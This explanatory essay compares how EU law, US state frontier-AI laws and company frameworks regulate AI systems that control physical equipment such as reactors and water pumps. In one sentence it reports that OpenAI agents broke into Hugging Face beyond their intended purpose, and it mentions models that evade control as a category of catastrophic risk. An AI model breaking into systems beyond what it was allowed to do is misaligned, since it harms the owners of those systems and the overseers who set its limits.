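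Codes and keys also can't protect against a leader who orders a launch because of a false warning. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar hadn't confirmed the launch. An AI warning system that combined the satellite and radar data into a single verdict could have hidden that disagreement from him.

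## Do laws and company rules track physical control?

European Union law partly tracks physical control, because its strictest rules for AI systems depend on what a system is for and whether its failure would endanger people. US state laws on advanced AI depend on a model's training compute and its developer's revenue, so connecting a model to a chemical plant adds no duties under them. AI companies' safety frameworks depend mainly on what a model can do.

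### Rules based on use

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for *high-risk* systems. These include safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They also include safety components of products, such as lifts, that already need an independent safety assessment. The *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage its risks, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it.

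Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a model that opens valves by itself should need more oversight than one that only gives advice. But Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to act, so a system might pass inspection even if nobody could press its stop button in time.

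These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for products.

Providers can also keep selling a type of system that was on the market before its deadline, unless they significantly change its design. A plant could therefore install a new copy of a 2027 controller in 2030 without the high-risk duties ever applying to it. It is unclear whether retraining the controller would count as a significant change.

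The Omnibus moved most of the requirements for AI in machines such as factory robots into the EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this regulation becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The European Commission must add requirements that match the AI Act's level of protection, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

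The Machinery Regulation comes closer than the AI Act to regulating actuation. Under it, a machine with self-evolving or autonomous behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. This requirement, like ISO 10218's definition of a collaborative application, is hard to apply to a robot whose task keeps changing.

### Does commanding equipment make a system high-risk?

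Under the amended AI Act, a system can control equipment without being high-risk, or be high-risk without controlling any. The Act defines a safety component as one meant to reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. AI that only improves performance or convenience doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so a supplier can't avoid the rules just by calling a valve controller an energy saver.

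The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page from the Commission's help service, gives examples of how the Commission would apply the idea.

| AI system | Does it command equipment? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | Yes |
| Patrols a heating plant as a robot | Only its own movement | No |
| Translates between a transport control centre and drivers | No | Yes |
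| Measures pressure in a water network | No | Yes |
| Forecasts imbalances in a power grid | No | No |

Including the translator and the pressure sensor makes sense, since a wrong message or reading can lead a person or a controller to do something dangerous. Excluding the grid forecast is harder to defend. The Service Desk accepts that a bad forecast could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but leaves it out because the link to harm isn't direct.

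The page also describes two nearly identical systems that detect anomalies in grid data, but lists only one as high-risk. That one supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, while the other "enriches" an operator's decisions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, so the operator's presence can't fully explain the difference. The final guidelines should be out by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

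### Rules based on size and capability

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for *frontier models*, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models throughout the country.

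The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
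| Large developers must publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Extra duties for a model that controls machinery | None | None | None |

These laws address physical harm mainly after it happens. For example, a developer must report a loss of control that injures someone. Before any harm occurs, its framework has to address *catastrophic risk*, which is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or, without supervision, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

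This definition seems to leave out ordinary mistakes. Suppose a frontier model misreads a gauge and sends a bad set point, causing an explosion that kills 60 people. The model didn't help with a weapon or escape anyone's control, and its mistake is unlikely to count as murder or assault. The developer might have to report the explosion as a loss of control, a term the laws don't define, but its framework didn't have to address the risk beforehand.

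### Company frameworks

The largest AI companies had safety frameworks before any state required them. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework tracked whether a model could help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. OpenAI's newer protections depend on a model's stage of release, and a model doesn't move to a stricter stage when a customer connects it to a pump.

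Companies can restrict some uses through their contracts, as Anthropic did when it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare. They could also add a rule about machinery to their frameworks. All three states require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. So a voluntary promise about power plants would become legally binding, which might discourage a company from making one.

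The EU also regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities, while it regulates AI systems by their risks (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, briefing updated October 2026). The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. The EU is further along in enforcing these rules than those for high-risk systems. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

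### Three cases

The table applies these rules to three AI systems, assuming that the EU's postponed duties have started and that a large developer made both frontier models.

| Rules | Small model controlling a chemical reactor | Frontier model with no tools | Frontier model running a water plant's chlorine pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Possibly | Not unless sold for a high-risk use | Probably, and mostly for the plant |
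| EU duties for the most capable models | No | Yes | The same as with no tools |
| State laws | No | Yes | The same as with no tools |
| Company frameworks | No | Yes | Much the same as with no tools |

The small model is far below every computing threshold. A rule of thumb for the operations needed to train a neural network is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ is the number of pieces of training data. A controller with a million values, trained on a billion readings, needs about $6 \times 10^{15}$ operations. That is about 17 billion times too few for the state laws to apply, even if the reactor could kill more than 50 people.

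European law might not cover the small model either. Chemical production isn't on the list of high-risk infrastructure, so the model would be covered only if the reactor qualifies as a product. HumanXAI (2026) lists pressure equipment among the products covered, and a controller sold as part of a pressurized reactor could be high-risk if its failure would endanger people. A controller that the plant's own engineers add later may not count as part of a product.

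The plant's other safeguards might also affect whether the AI is classed as high-risk. The Service Desk excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines partly because separate safety systems keep working without it. If the Commission applied the same reasoning to controllers, a good safety instrumented system and relief valve could take the reactor's AI out of the high-risk class. That would be sensible, since those safeguards prevent most of the accidents. But the AI's supplier may never have seen the equipment on which the classification depends, and the classification should change if someone gives the AI access to the trip settings.

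Chemical-safety law in the United States requires plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to study their hazards and review changes to the process, whether or not they use AI. The joint guidance on AI in such plants is voluntary.

The rules cover the frontier model with no tools most completely, although it can't move anything. Its developer has to assess it, publish the results and report serious incidents. This is reasonable for dangers that need only text, such as instructions for a weapon. The rules do much less about everyday bad advice, such as a wrong chlorine dose that an operator types in.

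Connecting a frontier model to the chlorine pump greatly increases the danger at that plant but does not change the developer's duties under the state laws. In the EU, the water supply is on the high-risk list, but an explanatory note in the original Act describes safety components of infrastructure as things the infrastructure can function without, which seems to exclude a main controller. The 2026 amendment is the better guide because it is in the binding text and covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health.

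The plant's operator would then take on most of the legal responsibility. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a company that repurposes someone else's AI for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. A town's water company, for example, would have to document and test a model whose training it knows little about.

Military systems fall outside both approaches. The AI Act excludes them, and the state laws don't count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk. The Pentagon has its own policy, Directive 3000.09.

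### Why regulate by use or by capability?

Regulating by use focuses on situations where people could get hurt. It can cover a cheap controller in a dangerous place and exempt a powerful model used to edit essays. Its main weakness is that it relies on a system's *intended purpose*, which the provider has to describe, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not intended for that purpose. A rule based only on intended connections would have missed the danger, whereas a rule based on capability at least requires the developer to check whether a model can break into other systems.

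Regulating by capability also lets governments act before a model reaches its users and supervise only a few companies. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. The state's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a much narrower, "very light-touch" law that relies on transparency.

However, computing power is a rough measure of capability. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a developer could match a $10^{26}$-operation model after three years with $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ operations, an eighth of the threshold. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller general-purpose models may become dangerous and need another law. Even that law might not cover a reactor's controller, which isn't a general-purpose model.

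### Who knows what a model will be connected to?

A developer usually can't know in advance what its customers will connect a general-purpose model to, and Anthropic's study of tool calls showed that the developer may not find out afterwards either.

Treating every general-purpose model as if it ran a chemical plant would be wasteful. Suppose a model has a million business customers and 1 in 100,000 connects it to hazardous equipment. A full industrial safety review before release would delay all million customers because of 10 sites. The review would also leave out much of what matters at those sites, such as whether the relief valve is large enough and whether the model can change the trip settings.

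It makes sense for the EU to hold the company that connects a model to equipment responsible, because that company knows what the equipment can do. The amended Act also requires the original provider to give that company technical documents, known failure modes and access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

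That exemption is fair to a company that doesn't want its chatbot controlling a refinery. But it gives every developer a reason to add the same prohibition to its terms and keep selling to everyone. A plant that ignored the prohibition would still get the general documentation that the Act requires for companies building on a model, but it might not learn about the failures that matter most for its equipment. The EU could reduce this problem by requiring developers to publish known failure modes relevant to physical control, whatever their terms prohibit.
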